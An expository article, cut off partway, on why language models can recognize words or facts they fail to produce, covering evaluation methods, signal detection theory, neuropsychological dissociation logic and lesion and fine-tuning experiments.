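# Dissociations between recognizing content and producing it in language models

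## What are recognition and production in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given any stretch of text. Recognition is responding correctly to content the user supplies, for instance by picking the right answer from a list, confirming a statement or sorting a message into a category. In production, the user leaves the content out and the model generates it.

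A model often has one of these abilities without the other. It may fail to produce the word that fits a definition but still pick that word out of four options. It may also write fluent text that it then misjudges or cannot describe. Many tests measure only one of the abilities, so a score may not reflect the other. These gaps also affect how reliably a model can check text, including its own.

### One network, two jobs

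Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The usual kind of model, an autoregressive one, builds the probability of a whole text out of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines such models by this rule. For a text of three tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, it comes to

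$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b)$$

and longer texts add one factor per token. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, determine every factor. Apply the formula to a finished text and the result is a score for that text. To write, a program takes the model's probabilities for the next token, selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until a special end symbol comes up. The weights stay the same in both uses.

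The rule for choosing each token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws one at random according to the probabilities, so repeated attempts can give different answers.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain that a forced choice and an open answer to the same question draw on the same distribution over possible continuations. The forced choice requires less, because the correct answer only has to be more probable than the other options. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Sydney 50%, Canberra 30% and Perth 2%. Greedy decoding writes "Sydney", which is wrong, but a choice between Canberra and Perth based on the same probabilities is correct. If Sydney is added to the options, the choice is wrong too, so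 a recognition score depends partly on which options are offered.

A base model has learned only to continue text from a large corpus, while a post-trained model has had further training on instructions and feedback so that it answers requests. As the network processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from the activations. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour without altering its weights. A lesion is deliberate damage done to weights or components to see which abilities fail.

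A prefill is text that someone places in the model's own turn, as though the model had written it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, prefilled the first token of the correct answer to trivia questions and let the model continue. The method makes sense because each token depends on the earlier ones, so a wrong opening leads to a wrong answer. In one model they examined closely, Llama-3.1 8B, uncertainty peaked at the first answer token and fell sharply afterwards. Recognition doesn't have this weak point because the test supplies the whole answer.

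### Why measures of recognition disagree

Researchers measure recognition in at least five ways. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to two texts, give it a multiple-choice question, ask it for a yes/no judgment, have it describe or define the item, or train a probe. The results can differ a lot, so a claim that a model "recognizes" something is hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used.

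Probability scoring reads a model's probabilities directly, without asking it a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) describes testing subject-verb agreement this way, by comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The same fragment can also be put inside a question about which word is likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give identical probabilities both times. The six models Hu and Levy tested (small by today's standards, up to the GPT-3.5 generation) did not, and direct measurement generally did as well as the question or better. With the question, the model must also interpret the request and report on a sentence. Hu and Frank later found, across 13 base models, that the loss in performance from this added task tends to be smaller in larger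 models.

The order of the options can also affect a model's explicit choices. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) scored 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one correct and one incorrect. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences, and also asked each model which sentence was correct, once in each order. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs. Those models answered "A" or "B" mostly regardless of which sentence it labeled. One model had the third-highest prompted accuracy but answered consistently on fewer than one pair in five. Instruction tuning mattered more than size here. A base model with 12 billion parameters answered by position, while an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion answered by content about two times in three.

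The accuracy measured by probability scoring also depends on how the score is calculated. The Ukrainian vocative, the form for addressing someone by name, tends to take more tokens than the ordinary form, and each extra token lowers the total probability by multiplying it by another number below one. Babarytskyi and colleagues got an average accuracy of 0.153 on the vocative from total probabilities and 0.323 after dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. Both are well below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so the models usually assign the wrong form a higher probability under either method.

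Results can similarly differ when a single answer has several variants. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a small example in which one option can be spelled in tokens in two ways, each with probability 0.25, and another in only one way, with probability 0.40. Summing over the variants favors the first option, 0.50 to 0.40, but greedy decoding produces the second, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

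*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares three ways to score a multiple-choice item: score the text of each option with no letters shown, score the text with letters shown, or score only the letter. In its constructed example, the right answer is "bottlenose dolphin" under text scoring and "(B)" under letter scoring. Letter scoring requires the model to match the answer to its letter, so a model that can identify the right answer may still choose the wrong letter.

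Options can also give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and a chance score of 10%. This does not prove that models take such shortcuts when they see the question, but it does make a correct choice weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing also raises scores. With five options, a model that has the answer to 60% of questions and guesses at the rest will score 68% on average.

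*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six current chatbots on one day's news questions, first with five answer options and then with none. Every chatbot whose gap it lists was less accurate when it had to produce an answer than when it could choose one. The drop ranged from about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22% for GPT-4o-mini.

A yes/no question doesn't need a list of options, but it can introduce a different bias, since a model that answers "yes" to everything will confirm every true statement. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore also measure whether the model rejects false candidates. They point out that the choice of falsehood matters, because "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

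Describing or defining a word involves both recognition and production. The model has to recognize the word the researcher supplies and produce the definition, so a failure may come from either.

Probes have the opposite problem because they require no behaviour at all. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would succeed in naming a word. The average failure rate of five other models on the same word predicted the outcome better than any of the probes. A probe may therefore be detecting how hard a word is, which doesn't show that the model uses that information, let alone has access to it when it answers.

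### One word in two tests

In the same study, Xia and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, for the word that means, roughly, the belief that a country should run its foreign affairs without consulting other countries. The correct answer was "unilateralism". In open production, where the model sees no candidates, it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, one greedy and 20 sampled. They then showed it four options, rotating them so that the correct word appeared in each position once. It picked "unilateralism" all four times.

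Each item given both tests falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for this model on the 1,503 English items.

| | Picks the word from four options | Does not pick it |
|---|---|---|
| **Names the word from the definition** | The ordinary case: about 98.5% of the words it names reliably | About 1.5% of the words it names reliably |
| **Never names it in 21 attempts** | 253 words, "unilateralism" among them | 18 words |

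"Reliably" means in at least 6 of 20 samples, and "picks" means picks in at least three of the four rotations. A few borderline items are not in the table.

When a model both produces a word and picks it from a set of options, the results suggest that the model has the word and can retrieve it. A single production test would have been enough to support that conclusion.

In a few cases, the model named the word but did not pick it from the options. This looks paradoxical, since the model had already produced the answer. With so few cases, the most likely causes are in the test. The model may prefer one position, or a wrong option may fit the definition nearly as well as the right one. Hu and Frank similarly suggest that deliberately difficult wrong options could explain why production beats forced choice in some studies. The rotation rule catches the simplest failure, because a model that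 always answered "A" would be right in only one of the four rotations and so would count as not recognizing the word.

When a model picks the right word from a list but doesn't produce it from the definition, the error is recognition-only. The model may have the word but fail to retrieve it, or it may have no firm link between word and definition and work out which option fits best. Xia and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the right answer with the best-fitting wrong one. Across models and languages, that decoy drew 27.6% to 41.2% of choices, so models can choose by inference from the options. When the right word was restored, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. For "unilateralism", there is better evidence that the model has the word but fails to retrieve it. The model produced the word in 20 of 20 samples when the prompt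 gave its first letter, *u*, but in 0 of 20 when it tried again without the letter and 0 of 20 with a wrong letter.

When a model neither names an item nor picks it, the obvious explanation is that the model doesn't know it, but these failures don't prove that. Zero successes in 21 attempts are compatible with a chance of up to about 14% per attempt. When Xia and colleagues ran 20 more samples with no hint, the models produced 11.2% of the English words they had previously failed to name. "Cannot produce" therefore always means that the model did not produce the item in a given number of tries with a given prompt.

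Which cell an item falls into also depends on the recognition test. On four of the models, recognized failures outnumbered unrecognized ones by 10 to 1 in English. The ratio dropped to 3.9 to 1 when a word counted as recognized only if the model still answered correctly with harder wrong options and also defined the word correctly. One item in one cell is weak evidence of how the abilities relate, so arguments about dissociation, the separation of one ability from another, require comparisons across many items or conditions.

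### Recall and recognition in people

Memory researchers make the same distinction between recall, producing an item from memory, and recognition, identifying it when it is presented. Davidson and colleagues note that in some theories the two have related but partly distinct mechanisms. The best-known everyday case of recognition without recall is the tip-of-the-tongue state, which Brown and McNeill studied experimentally in 1966. The speaker cannot say the word but can reject wrong suggestions, often guess its first letter, and recognize it when someone else says it. Also in 1966, Tulving and Pearlstone distinguished available memories, which are stored, from accessible memories, which can be retrieved at that moment. A good cue can make an available memory accessible, and in tip-of-the-tongue states the first sound of the word works especially well.

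People's advantage in recognition is not always large. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which people failed to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions and then chose from four options. They chose correctly 33.7% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The models did far better on questions they had failed to answer, but the materials were different, so the comparison shows only that the human and model patterns need not have the same cause.

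Children give a second parallel. Hu and Frank cite work in which infants of six to nine months looked towards objects that an adult named, well before they could talk, and later on children still tend to understand particular forms before they produce them. This is partly because speaking involves more than understanding does, such as planning the movements of the mouth. A language model has no such movements to plan and is trained to generate text, so if it still recognizes more than it produces, there must be a different explanation.

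### What formal language theory adds

One possible explanation is that recognition and production differ in difficulty for any system. In formal language theory, a grammar is a finite set of rules that defines a set of strings. One can use the rules to generate a string or to check whether a given string is allowed. Peyrichou (2026) argues in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* that these two uses define the same set of strings but differ in how much computation they require, in ambiguity, and in the information each starts with.

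The time needed for recognition and generation depends on the grammar. For the simplest class, the regular languages, both take time proportional to the length *n* of the string. For context-free grammars, which allow phrases inside phrases, generating some string or other still takes about *n* steps, while the standard recognition algorithm takes time proportional to *n*³ (the best known method, about *n*^2.37). For context-sensitive grammars, recognition is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. The recognizer also has to deal with ambiguity. A speaker who says "I saw the man with the telescope" has one structure in mind, but the listener hears a sentence that fits two.

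Production has looked easier than recognition so far, the reverse of what "unilateralism" suggests, because the generator could write any string. Production can become the harder task when the output has to meet a requirement. Peyrichou cites a 1992 proof by Brew that generating a sentence from a given collection of words is NP-complete even with a context-free grammar, although checking whether a finished string is grammatical still takes little computation. A recognizer always has to work with the input it is given, whereas a generator is constrained only in some tasks. Answering a question with one right answer is a severely constrained task.

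Results on autoregressive models support the same conclusion. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, assuming P ≠ NP, there can be an efficient model and an efficiently checkable condition for which no efficient autoregressive model generates exactly the permitted outputs. Greedy decoding does not search for the most probable complete text, and *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* adds that this search can be hard even when computing the next token is easy.

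A model that produces text can also be used to recognize valid text. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) describes how a network that predicts which symbols may come next can serve as a recognizer by rejecting a string as soon as it contains a symbol outside the predicted set. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) classifies a statement as valid if a base model's probability for it is above a threshold. A model that seldom generated errors would then also be a good classifier, so a model must generate errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. This limits how far production can exceed recognition, but only when recognition is measured by applying a threshold to the model's probabilities. It doesn't establish how a chatbot will answer when a user asks whether a statement is true.

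Training a network in either recognition or production does not guarantee that it will be good at the other. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) reports training networks directly to accept or reject strings. Adding next-token prediction as a second training goal sometimes helped, but no single extra goal helped in every case.

Peyrichou regards large language models as the hard case for the thesis, since the same weights both generate text and score it, but argues that the two tasks still differ in the computation they need and in how they fail, which seems right. A transformer, the standard design, can score a finished text in a single pass but needs a new pass for every token it writes. Peyrichou also claims that such a model yields only a probability and no parse tree. This is true of the score alone, but not of a model that answers prompts, since Hu and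 Levy mention work that tests models on drawing syntax trees.

Davidson and colleagues separate three kinds of generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. In a computational gap, finding a solution takes search and checking it does not. Complexity theory covers only this kind. An aesthetic gap means preferring better work than one can make. A factual gap needs a different explanation, because naming the capital of France takes almost no search. Their explanation is that a verdict is a choice among a few tokens, whereas an answer is a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary, and each step can go wrong.

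## What does a dissociation prove, and what does it not?

A model that picks a word from a list but never produces it may have separate mechanisms for recognizing and producing words. Neuropsychologists have made this kind of inference from patients with brain damage since the nineteenth century, and have disagreed since at least the 1960s about when it is justified. Most of that disagreement is about the logic of the inference, so it applies to language models too.

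### From two aphasias to a rule of method

The classical dissociation is between producing language and understanding it. The physician Paul Broca described patients who could no longer speak but still understood speech. Carl Wernicke described others who spoke fluently but in a jumble, and who no longer understood what they heard. Post-mortems showed damage in a different area of the brain for each group. The obvious interpretation was that speaking and understanding have separate centres, although neuroscientists now consider the anatomy more complicated. The contrast between the groups is also imperfect, because the jumbled speech of Wernicke's patients shows that they had trouble with production too.

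*Double Dissociation* (Davies) reconstructs how the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber arrived at the modern rule in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. If the same patients still discriminate well by touch, the temporal lobes might serve vision and not touch, or they might serve both, with vision more easily impaired. To decide between these explanations, Teuber wanted patients with damage elsewhere in the brain who showed the opposite pattern, with touch impaired and vision spared. He called the combination a double dissociation and thought it amounted to "conclusive proof".

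Teuber was asking about places in the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists later used the method to identify the components of the mind, and dropped the condition that the two patients' damage must be in different places. One early success came from research on memory. After surgery on the temporal lobes, patient HM could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the standard theory of the time, in which everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory, because HM could have lost something that only the later stage needs. The same theory implied that nobody should show the reverse pattern, but patient KF could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new pairs of items normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first told the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice about KF, he replied that this was theoretically impossible.

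KF's dissociation alone counted against the theory. A one-way gap can therefore be strong evidence against a specific theory that rules it out, even though it is poor evidence for two separate processes in general.

The method assumes that the mind consists of partly independent components, that damage only removes components and leaves the rest working as before, and that all healthy people share the same basic arrangement. Without the last assumption, we could learn nothing about one patient's deficit from another's. Alfonso Caramazza, who spelled out two of these assumptions in 1986, also argued against averaging over patients, because two people with the same diagnosis may have lost different components.

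Even with these assumptions, a double dissociation doesn't logically entail separate components, as Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never really relied on such a deduction. They look for the theory that best explains their patients, and a better one can always turn up.

### Variables, processes and tasks

To see which theories a given pattern excludes, it helps to keep three things apart, as Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, did. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, restate their scheme. Variables, *v*, are whatever the researcher changes or compares, such as a lesion, a prompt or a type of item. Processes, *p*, are the hidden abilities inside the system, each working more or less efficiently. Tasks, *t*, are the scores one can observe. Variables affect processes, and processes determine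 scores:

$$p_i = f_i(v_1, v_2, \dots), \qquad t_i = g_i(p_1, p_2, \dots)$$

We can observe only the *v*s and *t*s. In the patterns below, *R* is the recognition score and *P* is the production score.

| Pattern | Comparison | Recognition | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | Intact system against condition *a* | *R* unchanged | *P* lower under *a* |
| Double dissociation | Intact system against condition *a* | *R* unchanged | *P* lower under *a* |
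| | Intact system against condition *b* | *R* lower under *b* | *P* unchanged |
| Reversed association | Condition 1 against condition 2 | *R*(1) > *R*(2) | *P*(1) > *P*(2) |
| | Condition 3 against condition 4 | *R*(3) > *R*(4) | *P*(3) < *P*(4) |

A single dissociation may also go the other way, with recognition impaired and production spared. In a reversed association, the two comparisons may share a condition.

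In a single-process theory, the same *p* determines both scores. A two-process theory has a *p*₁ and a *p*₂. Either each task has its own process (Kadlec and van Rooij call this "process pure") or the tasks share at least one. The two processes are functionally dependent if the value of one fixes the value of the other, so that *p*₁ = *h*(*p*₂) for some function *h*. Otherwise they are functionally independent. Two independent processes could still sit in the same neurons or weights, because these definitions don't involve location.

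### Why a single dissociation is weak

Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern does not show that the two kinds of word have separate reading systems. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. Damage reduces a resource that both tasks share, and the more demanding task suffers first.

Open-ended production is usually harder than choosing from a few options, and signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under noise, shows how large a gap this difference alone can create. Suppose each candidate answer evokes some strength of memory, and the system always picks the strongest. Strengths for wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the strength for the right answer follows one with the same standard deviation and mean *d*′ (read "d-prime"). The system's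 only parameter is *d*′, which measures how well memory separates right answers from wrong ones.

With two options, the right one wins if its strength exceeds that of a single rival. The difference between the two strengths has mean *d*′ and standard deviation √2, so the probability of a correct choice is

$$P_2 = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For *d*′ = 2 this is Φ(1.414), or 0.921.

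With *m* candidates, the right answer has to beat *m* − 1 rivals at once. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes the calculation for independent candidates: take each strength the right answer might have, multiply its likelihood by the probability that all the rivals fall below it, and add up the results. With φ for the density of the standard normal distribution,

$$P_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

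For *d*′ = 2 and *m* = 1,000, the integral is 0.120. A rough hand calculation gives a similar value. The strongest of 999 wrong answers has a strength above 3.2 about half the time. The right answer has a mean strength of 2, so it exceeds 3.2 when it is more than 1.2 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about 11.5% of the time.

A system with one memory strength and one rule picks the correct answer 92% of the time from two options and 12% of the time from a thousand. Changing *d*′ simulates damage to that strength.

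| *d*′ | Correct with 2 options | Correct with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 41% |
| 2 | 92% | 12% |
| 1 | 76% | 2% |

A drop from 4 to 3 lowers production by about 35 percentage points and recognition by less than 2. On a test of a few hundred items, a researcher could easily report that the damage impaired production and spared recognition, a textbook single dissociation, even though one process produced both results.

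It therefore makes sense to compare values of *d*′ rather than percentages. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, published figures for converting between the two, and Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, later found nearly identical values and a simple approximation. If the recognition and production scores both convert to a *d*′ of about 2, a single strength is enough to explain them.

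The conversion is less reliable for language models. It assumes unbiased choices, but many models favor options in certain positions. It also assumes that the alternatives are independent, but "isolationism" is much easier to confuse with "unilateralism" than a random noun is. In open production, nobody knows the number of serious alternatives, *m*, so two values of *d*′ may differ only because someone guessed *m* wrongly.

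Still, the counts for Qwen2.5-72B in the previous section look much like what we would expect if recognition and naming both depended on a single strength. The model recognized most of the words it never named and nearly all of those it named reliably. The effect of the first letter fits too, because the hint eliminates most competing words. These results don't establish that the model uses only one process for both tasks, but the gap between them is not by itself a reason to assume two.

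### When a double dissociation is not enough

A second patient with the reverse pattern removes the simplest version of this problem if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks, which is the comparison Shallice recommends. Comparing each patient's own two scores is not enough. Suppose a single system serves both tasks, and that the score on task A hardly drops with mild damage but then collapses, while the score on task B declines steadily. In an invented example, a patient with 20% damage might get 98 on A and 80 on B, and a patient with 80% damage might get 5 on A and 20 on B. The first patient is better at A than at B and the second is better at B than at A, which resembles a double dissociation. But the first patient outperforms the second on both tasks, and the two differ only in how much damage the system has suffered.

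This stricter pattern rules out a single shared resource if more of the resource never hurts either task. But some quantities help one task and hurt another, and Dunn and Kirsner point out that a single process can then mimic even a double dissociation. Davies describes a network in which Christopher Kello and colleagues produced both deficits by varying only the input gain, a number that multiplies the signals arriving at the network's middle layer. The network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rule when they lowered the gain, and better on the exceptions when they raised it.

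Dunn and Kirsner propose the reversed association as an alternative. In an example, again with invented scores, an intact model gets 90 on recognition and 60 on production. One lesion takes it to 80 and 40, and a different lesion takes it to 70 and 50. The first lesion lowers both scores, but the model with the second lesion has a lower recognition score and a higher production score than the model with the first.

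The proof that no single process can do this requires each score to depend monotonically on the process, meaning that the score either always rises or always falls as *p* rises.

1. Suppose both scores rise with *p*. Recognition is higher under the first lesion than under the second, so *p* must be higher too. Production must then also be higher under the first lesion, but it is lower. If both scores fall with *p*, the same contradiction follows.
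2. Suppose instead that one score rises with *p* and the other falls. Then they can never move together, but between the intact model and the first lesion they do.

There are no other cases, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Either there is more than one process, or a score does not depend monotonically on the process. Input gain, for example, has a non-monotonic effect. The network performs best when gain is near the value at which it learned, and worse when gain is too high or too low. Steering a language model may be similar, since a small push could help where a large one garbles the output. If so, a reversed association across steering strengths would be poor evidence of two processes.

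Dunn and Kirsner also thought that a reversed association shows the processes to be functionally independent. Kadlec and van Rooij refute this with a counter-example in which one process completely fixes the other. Let a task score be the sum of two processes, and let the second process fall as the first rises:

$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2, \qquad p_2 = -(p_1)^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad t_1 = p_1 - (p_1)^2$$

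The relationships are all monotonic. The score on the first task, *t*₁, rises with each process when the other is held constant, and *p*₂ falls steadily as *p*₁ grows. But the slope of *t*₁ with respect to *p*₁ is 1 − 2*p*₁, so the score rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on a second task always rises with *p*₁, both scores rise as *p*₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.4, but the first falls while the second keeps rising as *p*₁ goes from 0.6 to 0.8, which produces a reversed association.

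The published example requires both processes to be non-negative but then makes *p*₂ negative. Setting *p*₂ = 1 − (*p*₁)² for *p*₁ between 0 and 1 fixes this small error without changing the shape of the curve.

If scores are assumed to be monotonic, a reversed association shows that there are at least two processes. Concluding that the processes are independent takes more. It is enough to assume either that each task has a process no other task uses and *h* is also monotonic, or that all the functions rise together. Kadlec and van Rooij note that under the second assumption, a reversed association is no longer needed to rule out a single process, because one pair of conditions with opposite changes is enough. Either assumption would be hard to defend for recognition and production in a language model, since both presumably use the same knowledge of words.

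### The dispute over neural networks

Psychologists tested the traditional inference by building small neural networks and damaging them. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports the best-known result, from a network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. The network imitates a contrast between two real patients, one of whom read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones.

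The network had learned 40 words. Signals ran forward from letters to features of meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections then refined the rough result into an exact meaning. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, which gave the loop more information to use. Removing 20% of the forward connections from the letters severely impaired abstract words but relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees.

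Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, regards the dispute with Plaut as mostly about the word "module". If two sets of connections matter to different degrees for two kinds of words, it's not surprising that damaging one set has the opposite effect from damaging the other, and some people would call those sets modules. The more serious question is whether opposite deficits can come from damage to a system whose parts all do much the same work. Bullinaria and Chater (1996), in *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization*, replied that such deficits typically don't "scale up" to larger networks.

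The reason is that each output unit adds up contributions from many hidden units, the units between input and output. Bullinaria compared each contribution with the total in networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned a mixture of regular and irregular items. In the smaller network, many single contributions were larger than the total because others cancelled them. Losing one connection could therefore flip an answer, and which items failed was largely luck. In the larger network, few contributions were that big. Damage shrank all the totals gradually, and the items the network had learned best survived longest. Regular items always outlasted irregular ones of the same frequency, leaving only a single dissociation. Bullinaria warns that avoiding such accidents can take tens or hundreds of times more hidden units than the task requires.

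Bullinaria found an exception. If irregular items appear about 30 times as often as regular ones in training, frequency and regularity roughly balance. Light damage then mostly removes regular items, heavy damage mostly removes irregular ones, and suitable amounts of two types of damage produce a true cross-over. This takes careful tuning, but it may be less artificial than it sounds, because rare irregular words tend to die out or become regular, so the irregular words a language keeps are often common.

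In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) returned to Plaut's problem with a simpler network. It used 80 words and had no hidden layer, only connections from letters to meanings and among the meaning units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each and removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections at random. After damage to the letter-to-meaning connections, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words. The first result goes beyond Bullinaria's point about terminology, because both deficits came from a single set of connections. But the network is small, and Bullinaria expects such accidents in small networks. The researchers also counted any imbalance between the two kinds of words, however slight,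 as a selective deficit.

Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that double dissociations of this sort are just the two tails of a bell curve. If a network is damaged enough times, a few copies will end up much worse at one task and a few much worse at the other. Davies gives figures from a later experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained one network on English plurals and past tenses and made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a different random 1% of its connections. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse.

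That single copy is enough to refute the idea that a double dissociation logically requires two mechanisms. As a statistical matter, the experiment gives Bullinaria and Chater some support, since nearly all the dissociations went the way they would predict. There are about 94 million ways to pair 13,720 copies, and 126 of those pairs form a double dissociation, or roughly 1.3 in a million. Davies uses this figure to show how the evidence ought to work. For a one-route theory *T*₁, a two-route theory *T*₂ and an observed double dissociation *D*,

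$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The experiment estimates *P*(*D* | *T*₁). To find out whether *D* favours two routes, researchers would also have to damage a two-route network in the same way and count how often *D* occurs. The calculation also assumes a pair drawn at random. A researcher who searches all the copies for the most striking pair will find one whichever theory is true.

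Opposite deficits can also come from damage at different stages. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a small network design on regular and irregular past tenses. The undamaged network got everything right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it reached 75% on regular verbs and 22% on irregular verbs. When they hid the regular ending in 60% of the training examples, it reached 38% on regular verbs and 97% on irregular verbs. This cross-over is strong, but one of the two deficits came from the training data. A language model that produces something badly might likewise have an intact production mechanism but have seen few examples.

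Some arguments against inferring separate systems from double dissociations don't rely on neural networks. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines inferring the structure of the digestive system from allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, yet both foods go through the same digestive system apart from some small chemical differences. Chater's other example concerns back-up strategies. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can still write sitting down. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* uses step-by-step damage to a simple electrical system to argue the converse, that even when a system does have modules, a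 double dissociation typically won't reveal them.

On a recognition test, a language model that cannot retrieve an answer can still infer one from the options.

### What carries over to language models

Models are in some respects better subjects than patients. A researcher can delete a set of weights, restore them, and delete them again, testing every item before and after. Neuropsychologists almost never know how a patient performed before the injury. Davies describes a long argument about reading that depends on this missing information. Plaut and colleagues explained why some patients can still read irregular words by assuming that people differ, before any damage, in how they divide the work between two reading routes. Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the rival theory, called the explanation circular. With a model, a researcher could measure the division of labour before doing any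 damage.

Copies also satisfy Caramazza's assumption of a shared arrangement exactly. Davies illustrates the value of this with a toy brain that has two locations. Suppose a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001 if there is one route. If there are two routes and each is spread over the whole brain, the probability is still 0.001. If the two routes are in separate places, it is 0.1 for patients with damage in different places and zero for patients with damage in the same place. With all these possibilities equally likely, a double dissociation favours two routes by 25.5 to 1. Knowing that the damage was in different places raises this to 50.5 to 1. The extra support disappears if the routes are as likely to have swapped places between the two patients as to have stayed put, but routes can't swap places between copies of one model.

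Two separately trained models may divide the work differently, or one may lack a component altogether. So a lesion that impairs recognition in one model and a lesion that impairs production in another do not establish a double dissociation in either.

The assumption that damage only subtracts holds in a limited sense. Deleting weights adds no new ones, and the remaining weights don't readjust unless someone retrains the model, whereas patients often recover quickly. But the components after the damaged one now receive activations unlike any they received in training, and they may produce new behaviour rather than the old behaviour with a piece missing. Fine-tuning and steering are not subtraction. If a model can still recognize something it no longer produces after further training, it may have lost the ability to produce it or learned to withhold it.

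A language model may not have separate components for recognizing content and producing it, and researchers use lesion experiments to test whether it does. Whether Bullinaria and Chater's reply applies to language models depends on how evenly the work is spread across components. Size alone doesn't settle this, because a very large model could still depend on a few components for a particular task. Researchers could adapt Bullinaria and Chater's test, which compares single contributions with the total, to these models.

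Lesioning a model is easy, which creates a risk that neuropsychologists faced less often because they had to wait for patients. Someone who tries ten thousand lesions and publishes the two with the most lopsided effects has selected the tails of Juola and Plunkett's bell curve. The remedy is to report the results of all the lesions, including how often each deficit occurred, and to retest the two chosen lesions on items that weren't used to choose them.

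## Why do models recognize facts that they cannot state?

Researchers can lesion a trained model to see what it loses, but they can also train a model on an invented fact and watch recognition and production develop. The factual generation-verification gap may arise because checking an answer involves fewer competing answers than producing one, because checking requires less exposure to the fact, or because the model learned the fact in only one direction.

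### Learning, losing and replacing a fact

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts in six areas, including medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight open models on those sentences alone. They used a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, whether Hoibalbali was the cure.

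The production score, *U*_G, is the average probability that the model gives the correct answer. Verification needs a score that counts both kinds of verdict. If users propose a wrong answer with probability α, it is

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{false})$$

A model that always gave the more common verdict would already score max(α, 1 − α), so the corrected score subtracts this:

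$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

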